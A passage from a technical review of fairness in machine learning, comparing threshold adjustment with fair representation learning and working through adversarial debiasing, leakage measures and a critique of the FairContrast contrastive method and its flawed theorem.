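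With d = 0.01, the loss per decision from adjusting thresholds is at most 0.028 higher than under the best rule that satisfies the criterion. But nobody knows R*, so nobody can measure d directly. The theorem gives a useful guarantee for a lender with plenty of data and a strong model, but a weak one for a lender whose score is poor for one group.

### Thresholds against other methods

Hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on threshold adjustment. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested such claims by training 11,000 models. Their main experiments used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records and four racial groups. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using four standard learning algorithms alone and combined with five fairness methods.

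Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons put threshold adjustment at a disadvantage in two ways. Many fairness methods leave a gap of a few percentage points, while researchers usually set thresholds to remove the gap completely, which lowers accuracy more. The methods also often started from different underlying models, so a better score could look like a better way of achieving fairness. To correct for this, they "unprocess" each fair model by keeping its score but choosing new thresholds for accuracy alone, which shows how good the score is. They then take the most accurate score and adjust its thresholds for every size of gap allowed.

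On all five tasks, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness. On three of the tasks, though, the most accurate model was trained with a fairness method. Longer training may be one reason, since one of these methods took about ten times as long to train as the standard algorithm.

These results are limited evidence about equality of opportunity. The study measured equalized odds, used only tabular data and let the thresholds depend on race. The only method it tested for learning fair representations dates from 2013 and was designed for demographic parity. That method lost a lot of accuracy, but this is little evidence about how methods that align only the favourable cases would perform.

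Newer studies mostly favour thresholds too. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic records generated with noise to protect real people's privacy. Adjusting a trained model's decisions gave the most stable balance of fairness and accuracy, while changing the training objective kept accuracy high but reduced disparities less. The method in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) controls several gaps between groups at once, including the gap in true positive rates. By design, it meets the chosen tolerances on the data used for the adjustment, or relaxes them as little as possible if it cannot.

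Adjusting thresholds can also widen the gap it is meant to close. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a popular threshold tool to data on lending, criminal justice, health and education. The tool reduced the gap in approval rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points. Each of the five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data not used to train the model. Narla measured demographic parity, but the problem may well be worse for equality of opportunity, because only the favourable cases in each group are used to set the thresholds.

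### Reasons to act earlier

The threshold method requires each applicant's group, which is often unknown. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a recommender system without data on its users' race or age. Developers may be able to collect this information for a small sample during development, but not for every user afterwards.

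This is a weaker objection than it seems, because a threshold rule can work with a guess about the group. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, derive the most accurate fair rule for this situation. For two groups and equality of opportunity, it amounts to approving a person with features x if

P(Y = 1 | x) + λ × [P(Y = 1, A = 1 | x) / P(Y = 1, A = 1) − P(Y = 1, A = 0 | x) / P(Y = 1, A = 0)] > c.

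Here c is the ordinary threshold, and λ is a number just large enough to bring the gap within the tolerance. The bracket is positive for people who resemble the favourable cases of group 1 more than those of group 0, so a positive λ gives them a bonus. If the features determine which group a person belongs to, the rule becomes one threshold per group. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) also covers decisions made without the protected attribute, in problems with more than two outcomes. But the lender has to estimate every applicant's race or sex to adjust their score, which many applicants would find at least as objectionable as being asked.

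The law may be a bigger obstacle. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which is almost exactly what the threshold method does. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on these and some other grounds, so a bank with a higher cutoff for men would take a serious legal risk. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. This permission covers building and checking a system, and does not override the EU's separate bans on direct discrimination. A model that uses the protected attribute only during training looks safer under both US and EU law, but it still uses the attribute, and a court might not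 accept the distinction between using it in training and using it in decisions.

A third reason is that many predictors may be built on one representation. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, distinguish the producer of a representation from the people who later build predictors on it. Adjusting thresholds corrects only one predictor. As Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Fair Learning*, the information about the group remains in the features, and the next predictor trained on them can use it again. If the producer could remove the problem from the representation itself, the people building predictors would not need to know anything about fairness.

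### What an aligned representation guarantees

Suppose that Z is independent of A given Y = 1. In other words, favourable cases have the same distribution of representations in every group. Any prediction head that receives only Z approves some set S of representations and refuses the rest, so its true positive rate in group a is

P(Z in S | Y = 1, A = a).

By assumption, this probability is the same for every a, for any S. Every head therefore satisfies equality of opportunity, including one that someone later trains without considering fairness, or even with the intent to discriminate.

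In practice the two distributions will differ somewhat. Call them P₀ and P₁. The gap in true positive rates is |P₀(S) − P₁(S)|, and the largest value this can take for any set S is by definition the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁. So for every head,

|TPR₀ − TPR₁| ≤ TV(P₀, P₁).

If Z has only a few possible values, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Suppose an encoder sorts people into three categories, and those who would repay a loan are distributed like this:

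| Representation | Men who would repay | Women who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 20% | 60% |
| High | 70% | 30% |

The distance is (0 + 40 + 40) / 2 = 40 percentage points, so the representation is far from independent of sex. Yet a head that approves everyone in the medium and high categories has a true positive rate of 90% for both sexes. So independence is sufficient for equality of opportunity but not necessary.

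The example also shows why the stricter condition is useful. The true positive rates were equal only for one particular head. If the lender becomes more cautious and approves only the high category, they become 70% for men and 30% for women, which is the largest gap the bound allows. Group-specific thresholds have the same weakness, because the lender must reset them whenever its costs change. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) calls a data distribution "ideal" if the best score has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. Any single threshold on that score then gives both groups equal rates.

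The total variation distance also measures how well someone could guess a person's group from Z. Among equal numbers of men and women who would repay, the best possible guesser who sees only Z is right with probability (1 + TV) / 2, which is 70% in the example. Accurate guessing therefore proves that the distance is large, but inaccurate guessing doesn't prove that it is small, because a better guesser might exist.

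The guarantee has several limits even in theory. It fails if the head receives features other than Z. Like the criterion, it allows false positive rates to differ and relies on the recorded outcomes. An encoder that gives everyone the same representation satisfies the criterion perfectly, so training must also reward accurate prediction.

### Training against an adversary

Beutel and colleagues pursued this kind of alignment by training an adversary, a second small network that predicts A from Z. The encoder feeds both the prediction head and the adversary, which each learn to reduce their own errors. But before the adversary's correction signal reaches the encoder, the program reverses its sign and multiplies it by a weight λ. The encoder therefore learns to increase the adversary's errors while still reducing the head's.

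The examples used to train the adversary determine which fairness criterion the training favours. If the adversary is trained on people with both outcomes, the encoder learns to remove group information from everyone's representation, which leads towards demographic parity. If the adversary is trained only on favourable cases, the encoder has to remove group information only from those cases, which leads towards equality of opportunity.

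A filter for dangerous content illustrates the difference between hiding the protected attribute only in favourable cases and hiding it in all cases. Here the protected attribute is a post's topic, and the favourable outcome is "not dangerous". If the adversary is trained only on harmless posts, the encoder learns not to record their topic. It can still record topic-specific features that make a post dangerous, such as particular slurs. Hiding the topic of every post would remove those features.

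Their experiments used the Adult data, with income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome and sex as the protected attribute. The encoder was a single layer of 128 units, and they averaged each result over ten training runs. Without an adversary, the model had these results on 8,140 test cases:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8233 |
| Gap between men and women in the share of high earners classified correctly | 0.0589 |
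| Gap between men and women in the share of low earners classified correctly | 0.1076 |
| Gap between men and women in the share predicted to be high earners | 0.1911 |

The gap of 0.0589 measures the violation of equality of opportunity. It is the smallest of the three gaps, so this model was already closer to equality of opportunity than to demographic parity.

The results matched the theory. Training the adversary only on high earners reduced the gap among high earners the most, and training it only on low earners did the same for low earners. Training it on both groups improved all three fairness measures. Accuracy usually fell.

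Training the adversary on equal numbers of men and women reduced every gap much more than training it on a random sample, and the results varied less between runs, but accuracy fell further. A likely explanation is that women make up only 15% of the high earners in the data. An adversary trained on a random sample of high earners can be right 85% of the time by always predicting "man", so training does little to make it learn the subtler clues that the encoder should remove.

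Beutel and colleagues also found that the adversary needs little data. In most cases, training it on 500 examples with a known sex, about 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect on the fairness measures. This is useful when the protected attribute can be learned only through an expensive survey. However, their curves for different sample sizes come from an adversary trained on low earners, so they are only indirect evidence about equality of opportunity. The study, a short workshop paper, also tested only one small network on one dataset.

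Hiding the group inside the model seems to be a stronger requirement than equal outcomes, so it may reduce accuracy unnecessarily. The example with three categories shows that a model can have equal true positive rates without hiding the group at all.

### New applicants and new tasks

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee fairness for every population and every task.

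Their argument about populations applies to any classifier that makes some mistakes and doesn't give everyone the same decision. If it approves some repayers and refuses others, the applicants could change so that the repayers in one group are all of the kind it approves and those in the other are all of the kind it refuses. The true positive rates would then be 100% and 0%. In the three-category example, this happens if the lender approves only the high category and opens a branch where every man who would repay has a high representation and every woman who would repay has a medium one. Even an encoder that had aligned the groups perfectly at the old branches would not prevent this.

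Real populations rarely change so drastically, and some changes don't affect the guarantee, which depends only on how Z is distributed among each group's favourable cases. If a recession doubles the number of defaulters in one group but the remaining repayers are similar to those before, every head still has equal true positive rates across groups. The same recession would usually violate demographic parity by changing that group's approval rate. Thresholds are vulnerable to the same changes as representations, but a lender with new data can reset a threshold in minutes, whereas realigning an encoder means retraining it and everything built on it.

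Suppose two tasks involve the same people but different outcomes, and the base rates differ between groups in at least one of them. Lechner and colleagues proved that no representation can allow perfect prediction of both outcomes and also guarantee equalized odds in both tasks for every classifier built on it.

Equality of opportunity on its own escapes this theorem, at least in principle. Suppose a representation records exactly two things, whether a person would repay a loan and whether they would pay their rent on time:

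| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would do both | 40 | 20 |
| Would only repay the loan | 10 | 5 |
| Would only pay the rent | 10 | 5 |
| Would do neither | 40 | 70 |

For both tasks, the base rate is 50% in one group and 25% in the other. But in each group, 80% of the people who would repay a loan would also pay their rent, and 80% of those who would pay their rent would also repay a loan. The representation therefore has the same distribution in both groups among people who would repay, and among people who would pay their rent, so every head satisfies equality of opportunity in both tasks.

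This depends on a coincidence in the data. Suppose 80% of loan repayers in one group also pay their rent, but only 60% in the other. A bank using a landlord's perfect predictor of rent payments would then approve 80% of loan repayers in the first group and 60% in the second. No encoder could prevent that without making at least one of the outcomes harder to predict. An encoder aligned for one outcome may therefore not be fair for another, which weakens the argument from reuse, although the argument still works for several predictors of the same outcome.

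### Leakage and measured gaps

Many researchers judge how fair a representation is by its leakage, which is how accurately an attacker can predict the protected attribute from Z. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, used two datasets to test whether low leakage goes with small gaps in true positive rates. In the first, the task is to classify tweets as happy or sad, and the protected attribute is whether the author writes African American or Standard American English. In the second, the task is to identify which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography, and the protected attribute is gender.

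The table shows six of the eight methods compared. The gap is the root mean square of each class's gap in true positive rate, taken over all classes, in percentage points.

| Method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: gap | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| Adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Resampling the training data | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
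| Giving the model the protected attribute | 100.0% | 9.9 | 100.0% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive loss, groups mixed overall | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Contrastive loss, groups mixed within each class | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |

The method with the least leakage on biographies had the largest gap in the table. The model that received the protected attribute directly had 100% leakage but one of the smallest gaps. Across all methods, the correlation between fairness of representations and fairness of decisions was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies.

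The correlations deserve little weight. Shen and colleagues ran each method five times, sorted the methods into five families, and drew thousands of simulated points from a distribution fitted to the runs. The number of distinct methods is still small, and one family contains only the model that deliberately uses the protected attribute. The individual results are more convincing, and they show that a model can reduce its gaps without hiding group membership, as adjusting thresholds also does.

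None of this contradicts the guarantee, which requires the group to be hidden among people with the same outcome, because Shen and colleagues measured leakage over all outcomes together. In the biographies, a representation that identifies surgeons and nurses correctly will reveal something about gender because the professions have different proportions of women, but this leakage doesn't harm equality of opportunity. Group differences within each of two classes can also cancel out when an attacker looks at both classes together.

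Even leakage close to chance can be too much. By the formula for the best guesser, a gap of 12 percentage points implies only that someone could guess the group correctly 56% of the time among favourable cases, if both groups are equally common. An attacker with 54% accuracy may look harmless next to one with 88%, but the gap could still be substantial, especially since a stronger attacker might be more accurate. Anyone using leakage as evidence for equality of opportunity should measure it on favourable cases only, with balanced groups and strong attackers, and should also report the true positive rates.

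### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Total variation distance is hard to estimate when a representation is a list of dozens of numbers, so researchers have recently looked for quantities that are easier to measure. Shi and colleagues use distance covariance, which compares the distances between people's representations with the distances between their protected attributes. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and it can detect complicated relationships without an adversary. During training, they penalize the distance covariance between Z and A within each outcome class. They prove that a small value limits the gap in true positive rates for every replacement head from a suitably restricted class. In their experiments, heads retrained on the finished representation kept most of the improvement in fairness.

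The class weighting could be a problem for equality of opportunity, because each class counts in proportion to the fourth power of its share of the data. If a quarter of the cases are favourable, the favourable class gets a weight of 1/82, or about 1.2%. The penalty could then be small even if the favourable cases of the two groups differ considerably. Someone interested only in equality of opportunity would do better to apply the penalty to the favourable class alone.

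*FairSSL* (2025) bounds the ratio between the groups' results for favourable cases, but only for linear heads, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in Z. The bound depends on the gap between the groups' average scores and on how much scores vary within each group.

Earlier methods estimate their bounds on the data used for training or tuning, so the bounds may not hold for new people. Luo and colleagues' method, FRG, sets aside part of the data for a final test. The user chooses a maximum gap and an acceptable probability of failure, such as 10%. FRG trains an encoder, trains an adversary to find the largest gap it can, and uses the held-out data to calculate a confidence interval for that gap. If the interval's upper limit is above the user's maximum, FRG returns no encoder.

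In tests on three datasets, with 20 training runs per setting, FRG kept the gap in approval rates within the chosen maximum in at least 90% of runs. Most of the six competing methods exceeded the maximum more often on at least some tasks. The FRG paper proposes running the procedure on favourable cases only to obtain the same guarantee for equality of opportunity. This requires knowing the outcome in advance, so the guarantee no longer extends to unknown tasks. The guarantee also assumes that future applicants come from the same population and that the adversary is the best possible one, although in practice the adversary is only an approximation of it.

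The restriction to favourable cases also leaves much less data for the test. In the Adult experiment, FRG set aside about 2,500 people. Roughly 590 of them would be high earners, and only about 90 of those would be women. If half of the high earners in each group got the favourable decision, a 90% confidence interval for the gap would extend about 9 percentage points in each direction. That margin is larger than the 5.9-point gap that Beutel and colleagues measured on the same dataset before any correction.

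## How does pairing favourable cases across groups work?

Beutel and colleagues aligned the groups indirectly, by penalizing the encoder whenever a second network, the adversary, could distinguish them. A contrastive loss aligns the groups without a second network. The developer picks pairs of people, such as a man and a woman who both earn a high income, and trains the encoder to give both members of each pair similar representations.

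FairContrast, by Tayebi and colleagues, works this way. Tayebi (2025) described a framework of this kind that spring in a doctoral dissertation, *Advancing Responsible AI*. Later that year, the FairContrast paper was accepted by a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### Learning from pairs

Contrastive learning became popular as a way to train image models without labels. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) made two altered copies of every photograph in a batch by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. One copy is the anchor and the other is its positive. The copies of all the other photographs in the batch are the negatives. The loss is low when the encoder's representation of the anchor is similar to that of its positive and different from those of the negatives.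 "Positive" here means the sample to move towards, not a favourable outcome.

The choice of pairs determines what the encoder learns to ignore. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder could match them by colour without recognizing anything in the picture. Chen and colleagues distort the colours to prevent this. Similarly, if an anchor's partner is always of the other sex, the encoder cannot match the two by sex and has to rely on something else they share.

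Table rows are harder to alter harmlessly than photographs. Adding noise to someone's marital status or number of children produces a person who could not exist. SCARF, an earlier contrastive method for tables, replaces 60% of each row's values with values from other rows. FairContrast avoids creating impossible people by using another real person's row as the positive example.

### The InfoNCE loss

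Contrastive losses usually measure how similar two representations u and v are by the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(u, v) = u·v / (|u| × |v|).

Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The similarity depends only on direction, so the encoder cannot change it by making its vectors longer.

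For an anchor i with the positive j, the InfoNCE loss is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where zᵢ is the anchor's representation, the sum runs over every sample k in the batch except the anchor itself, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The training program averages this over all anchors.

The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner from the batch when guessing by similarity. With ten equally similar candidates, it is 1/10 and the loss is log 10, or about 2.3. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the loss as a test of picking one positive out of a set, without the cosine or the temperature. According to *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025), researchers now usually use "InfoNCE" to mean the version with both.

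The temperature sets how much the loss concentrates on the most similar samples. Suppose one negative has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and another has 0.7. At τ = 1 the first counts 1.2 times as much as the second, and at τ = 0.1 it counts 7.4 times as much. Chen and colleagues tried four temperatures on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A simple classifier trained on the resulting representations was 59.7% accurate at τ = 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1, 60.7% at 0.5 and 58.0% at 1. FairContrast uses τ = 1 on all three of its datasets, a value Tayebi and colleagues chose by tuning on validation data.

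### Several positives for one anchor

When the outcomes are known, an anchor can have many positives. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, count every other sample of the anchor's class as a positive. Write P(i) for this set and |P(i)| for its size. The loss for anchor i is then the average of the InfoNCE losses over all its positives:

ℓᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σₚ log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₚ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

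where p runs over P(i) and k again runs over everyone except the anchor.

On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 69.3% with one positive per anchor to 76.6% with three and 78.5% with no limit. Taking the average inside the logarithm instead of outside reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 67.4%. Khosla and colleagues attribute this drop to less stable gradients, the values the program uses to adjust the encoder.

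If this loss works perfectly, all high earners end up close together, men and women alike. But if most high earners in a batch are men, most of a high-earning man's positives are other men, so the loss pulls him only weakly towards high-earning women. Tayebi and colleagues warn that a contrastive loss without a correction for bias can unintentionally separate the groups. They address this by controlling who is paired with whom.

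### The pairing rule

For the Adult census data, where men are the privileged group and a high income is the favourable outcome, FairContrast chooses partners as follows.

| Anchor | Positive |
|---|---|
| High-earning man | A random high-earning woman |
| High-earning woman | Another random high-earning woman |
| Low-earning man | Another random low-earning man |
| Low-earning woman | Another random low-earning woman |

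Only the first row contains cross-group pairs. In the German Credit data, where the protected attribute is age, split at 25, the rule pairs an older borrower with a younger one when both have good credit outcomes.

Tayebi and colleagues use cross-group pairs to discourage the model from relying on the protected attribute when it predicts the favourable outcome, an aim they explicitly link to equality of opportunity. They use same-group pairs to preserve the characteristics of each subgroup, so that the model stays accurate within subgroups and distinguishes clearly between them.

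The second reason makes sense because two low-earning women share their sex as well as their income, so an encoder trained on such a pair can keep using sex to match them. Equality of opportunity does not require hiding the group in unfavourable cases, as with Beutel and colleagues' filter for dangerous content.

The paper explains less fully why it treats high-earning men and women differently, saying only that the privileged group makes it harder for the classifier to be fair. The example below shows that the loss doesn't move men's representations towards women's and leave the women's alone, though one might expect it to.

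### The encoder, the head and the total loss

The contrastive loss trains only the encoder. To train the prediction head as well, FairContrast adds binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. If the head gives a person the probability q of the favourable outcome, the cross-entropy is −log q when the true outcome is favourable and −log(1 − q) when it is not. A high earner with q = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with q = 0.5 adds 0.69. The total is

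total loss = α × cross-entropy + contrastive loss,

where α is a weight. The program minimizes both parts at the same time, so the encoder has to make partners similar while still giving the head what it needs to separate high earners from low earners. Tayebi and colleagues varied α on the Adult data and found that the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity settled down once α was above 1.

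The networks for the other two datasets are about as small as the one for Adult. The encoder's three hidden layers have 32 units each for German Credit, and 128, 64 and 64 units for Heritage Health, a dataset of patient records. The head is the same size for all three datasets, and training lasts 100 passes through the data.

FairContrast applies the contrastive loss directly to Z, the representation that the head receives. Image models usually apply it to the output of a small extra network, which is discarded after training, as in Chen and colleagues and Khosla and colleagues. Chen and colleagues found that this keeps information in the representation that the loss would otherwise remove. In one test, they rotated images during training and then tried to recover the rotation. They succeeded 67.6% of the time from the representation before the extra network and 25.6% from the network's output,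 where chance is 25%.

That is an advantage for image recognition but would be a defect for fairness, because the loss could align men and women in the output of the extra network while the layer before it, which the head would use, still contained information about their sex. Without the extra network, the loss acts directly on the layer the head uses, so any alignment can affect the head.

After training, the model handles one applicant at a time. New applicants don't need to be paired, so nobody needs to know their group for that purpose.

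### One training step

Suppose the encoder gives each person a list of just two numbers, and a batch contains three people:

- a high-earning man at (1, 0), the anchor
- a high-earning woman at (0.6, 0.8), his positive
- a low earner at (−1, 0), the negative

All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is simply the sum of products. The man's similarity is 0.6 to the woman and −1 to the low earner. With τ = 1, the man's InfoNCE loss is

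−log [ e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^−1) ] = −log 0.832 = 0.184.

The gradient measures how the loss changes with each similarity. Pₖ is sample k's share of the denominator, which is 0.832 for the woman and 0.168 for the low earner. Reducing the loss raises the similarity between the man and his partner j, the woman, with a strength of (1 − Pⱼ)/τ, and lowers his similarity to each negative k with a strength of Pₖ/τ. Both strengths are 0.168 here.

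The similarity between two people depends on both of their vectors, so the gradient moves both to raise it. Each vector moves along the unit circle at a rate equal to the strength times the sine of the angle between the two. The sine for the man and the woman is 0.8, so each of their vectors moves at a rate of 0.168 × 0.8 = 0.134. The low earner's vector is already directly opposite the man's, so the sine is 0 and it stays still.

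The table shows the result of one step with a step size of 1, which is large enough to make the movement visible. The calculation then rescales each vector to length 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-earning man | (1, 0) | (0.991, 0.133) |
| High-earning woman | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.701, 0.713) |
| Low earner | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Similarity of man and woman | 0.600 | 0.790 |
| Similarity of man and low earner | −1.000 | −0.991 |
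| Loss | 0.184 | 0.156 |

The man and the woman have each turned 7.7 degrees towards the other. The man has become slightly more similar to the low earner, but this raises the loss by less than the pair's greater similarity lowers it. If the steps continued until the man and woman pointed the same way, directly opposite the low earner, the loss would be 0.127, the lowest possible at this temperature with one negative.

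The two members of a pair don't always move equally far, because the negatives push on the anchor too. If the low earner were at (−0.6, 0.8), the push away from the low earner would cancel the man's pull towards the woman. He would stay where he was, and the woman would move towards him.

Group sizes also matter. Women make up about 15% of the high earners in the Adult data, so 100 high earners produce 85 cross-group pairs that share 15 women. Each man is the anchor in one of these pairs, while each woman is the positive in between five and six on average. If the representations could move freely, these pulls alone would move the average woman more than five times as far as the average man, so the smaller group would mostly move to where the larger group already was. In a real training step, the representations don't move independently, because the step adjusts the encoder's weights and each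 change to a weight moves many people's representations at once.

With τ = 0.1 in this example, the loss would be about 0.0000001 and the pull some 150,000 times weaker than at τ = 1, because the man's partner is already much more similar to him than the only negative is. A real batch contains closer negatives, so the difference would be smaller, but the pull would still be weaker at the lower temperature. A low temperature mostly ensures that partners are closer to each other than to anyone else, whereas a temperature of 1 keeps pulling them together after that. This may be a good reason to use a higher temperature for aligning two groups than image models use, although Tayebi and colleagues don't give it.

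### The intended effect on decisions

Suppose the head uses only the first of the two numbers and approves anyone above 0.65. Before the training step, it approves the man, whose number is 1, and refuses the woman, whose number is 0.6. After the step, their numbers are 0.991 and 0.701, so it approves both. The head has not changed, and nobody has set a separate threshold for women.

Over many steps and pairs, the method is meant to make the representations of high-earning women, as a whole, overlap with those of high-earning men. If favourable cases have similar representations whatever their group, the head cannot use the group to decide among them. Perfect overlap would mean that Z is independent of A given Y = 1, and every head would then have equal true positive rates across groups. Tayebi and colleagues also offer a theorem meant to show that the pairing rule alone removes information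 about the group among people with the same outcome.

A fall in the loss doesn't prove that men and women are represented alike, because the loss measures partners' similarity only relative to the negatives. High-earning men and women can become closer to each other than to low earners and still occupy slightly different regions that a head could separate. In the example, the pair's similarity is only 0.79 after the step, and a head with a cutoff of 0.8 would approve the man and refuse the woman.

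### Favourable cases as negatives

FairContrast comes in two versions. One, which the paper calls self-supervised or unsupervised, uses the InfoNCE loss and treats all other samples in the batch as negatives, including other favourable cases. When a high-earning man is the anchor, the loss pulls one high-earning woman towards him and pushes the other high-earning women in the batch away.

If the example had a second high-earning woman at the same point as the first, (0.6, 0.8), each woman would have a share of 0.454 in the denominator. The man's partner would get a pull of 1 − 0.454 = 0.546, and the other woman would get a push of 0.454. If each is equally likely to be the partner, the average pull on each is (0.546 − 0.454)/2 = 0.046. Most of the force cancels out, but the remainder still points in the right direction.

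When a high-earning woman is the anchor, however, her partner is another woman and every high-earning man is a negative, so those terms push the groups apart. Whether the two groups of high earners end up together depends on the balance between the terms, and therefore on how many men and women there are and where they start.

The name "unsupervised" is also misleading. Self-supervised learning is attractive because it can use unlabelled data, such as records of loan applicants whom a bank refused and whose outcomes it never learned. But this version of FairContrast needs everyone's outcome and group to form its pairs, and it needs the outcomes again for the cross-entropy term. Both versions require the same information but use different contrastive losses.

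### How the pairs enter the supervised version

The supervised version is harder to reconstruct. Tayebi and colleagues print the loss of Khosla and colleagues, in which P(i), the anchor's set of positives, contains every other sample in the batch with the same outcome. Taken literally, this formula does not use the pairing rule. A high-earning man's positives are all the other high earners in the batch, mostly men, regardless of his partner under the rule.

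The formula also has mismatched indices. Its outer sum runs over k, but its terms depend on i, and its denominator sums over q, but the term inside contains k. These are probably misprints. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives the standard loss with consistent indices, but that loss also counts every sample of the same class as a positive, so correcting the indices doesn't restore the pairing rule.

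There are at least three ways to combine the rule with the loss. Take 100 high earners, 85 of them men and 15 women.

| Reading | Positives of a high-earning man | Share of them who are women |
|---|---|---|
| Printed loss on an ordinary batch | The other 99 high earners | 15% |
| Printed loss on a batch to which the program adds everyone's partner | 199 high earners, including the partners | 58% |
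| Only the chosen partner counts | One high-earning woman | 100% |

In the first reading, FairContrast would be ordinary supervised contrastive learning with no fairness mechanism, which can't be what Tayebi and colleagues intended. In the second, the rule changes who is in the batch. The 85 men bring in 85 women as partners and the 15 women bring in another 15, many of them repeats, so women go from 15% of the high earners to more than half. Any gain in fairness could then come from this resampling. Shen and colleagues found that, in one of their two datasets, resampling alone reduced gaps in true positive rates about as much as the adversaries did, so this possibility is worth testing.

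The third reading follows the description of the rule most closely. But it makes the supervised loss the same as InfoNCE, unless the program also removes other high earners from the denominator. The paper says that the negatives in this version come from different classes, which suggests that the program does remove them, but the printed denominator includes everyone except the anchor. If the program does remove them, the loss pulls men and women together without also pushing members of the same class apart, so the supervised version should align the groups more strongly than the other version.

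The paper also omits some details that matter for reproducing the method. It doesn't say whether the program draws new partners on every pass through the data. With fixed partners, each man would be matched to a single woman for all 100 passes, and his representation could adapt to her peculiarities instead of to high-earning women in general. The table of training settings gives neither the batch size, which determines the number of negatives, nor the α used for the main results. The rule as stated also assumes two groups, but the Heritage Health data divide age into nine. With nine groups, someone has to decide which are privileged and which of the others supply their partners, and the paper doesn't explain how this was done in its experiments.

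## Does the mathematics show that pairing removes group information?

Tayebi and colleagues claim to prove that their pairing rule alone makes the encoder keep information about the outcome and discard information about the group. The proof fails at several steps, and the worst error is a reversed sign. A sounder argument for pairing, based on distances, supports a weaker conclusion.

### The claimed theorem

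The theorem is about mutual information, I(U;V), which measures how much knowing U reduces uncertainty about V. I(Z;A) is 0 if Z and A are independent, and 1 bit if Z reveals with certainty which of two equally common groups a person belongs to. The conditional version, I(Z;A|Y), measures the same thing among people with the same outcome.

*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) describes equalized odds as zero mutual information between the decision and A given Y. I(Z;A|Y) is a reasonable quantity to reduce because, if it is zero, every head that receives only Z satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equality of opportunity.

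Let Z⁺ be the representation of the anchor's positive, and let π be the share of favourable anchors whose positive comes from the other group. In the Adult data π is about 0.85, because men make up 85% of the high earners and only they get cross-group partners. Proposition 3.2 of the FairContrast paper states that

I(Z;Z⁺) = I(Z;Y) + (1 − π) × I(Z;A|Y).

Theorem 3.3 then states that the encoder with the lowest InfoNCE loss is the one that maximizes

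I(Z;Y) − (1 − π) × I(Z;A|Y).

If this were true, FairContrast would need no adversary or fairness penalty, because ordinary contrastive training on the chosen pairs would preserve information about the outcome and remove information about the group. But the theorem covers only InfoNCE, not the loss used in the supervised version.

### The reversed sign

The second term is added in the proposition and subtracted in the theorem, and no step in between justifies the change. The proof itself ends with

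loss = −I(Z;Y) − (1 − π) × I(Z;A|Y) + log K,

where K is the number of negatives. Lowering this loss raises both information terms. Taken at face value, the proof shows that contrastive training makes the encoder record the group.

Tayebi and colleagues draw a corollary from the minus sign, so it is more than a misprint. They write that a large π, meaning many cross-group pairs, reduces the penalty on group information. By that reasoning, the penalty would be greatest if nobody had a partner from the other group, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do. They also report that increasing π narrows the gaps between groups in practice, but none of their experiments varies π.

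With the sign corrected, the identity supports the weaker claim that same-group pairs reward an encoder for recording sex, while cross-group pairs do not. If a woman's partner is always another woman, recording sex helps to identify the partner. At π = 1 the second term disappears, and only information about the outcome is rewarded.

But at π = 1, recording sex is neither rewarded nor penalised. An encoder that records everyone's sex does exactly as well as one that hides it, provided both are equally informative about the outcome. The cross-entropy term may then favour recording sex, since sex helps to predict income in the Adult data. By the identity, there is still a small reward for recording sex at π = 0.85.

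### The other steps

Even the corrected identity doesn't hold in general, and neither does its link to the loss.

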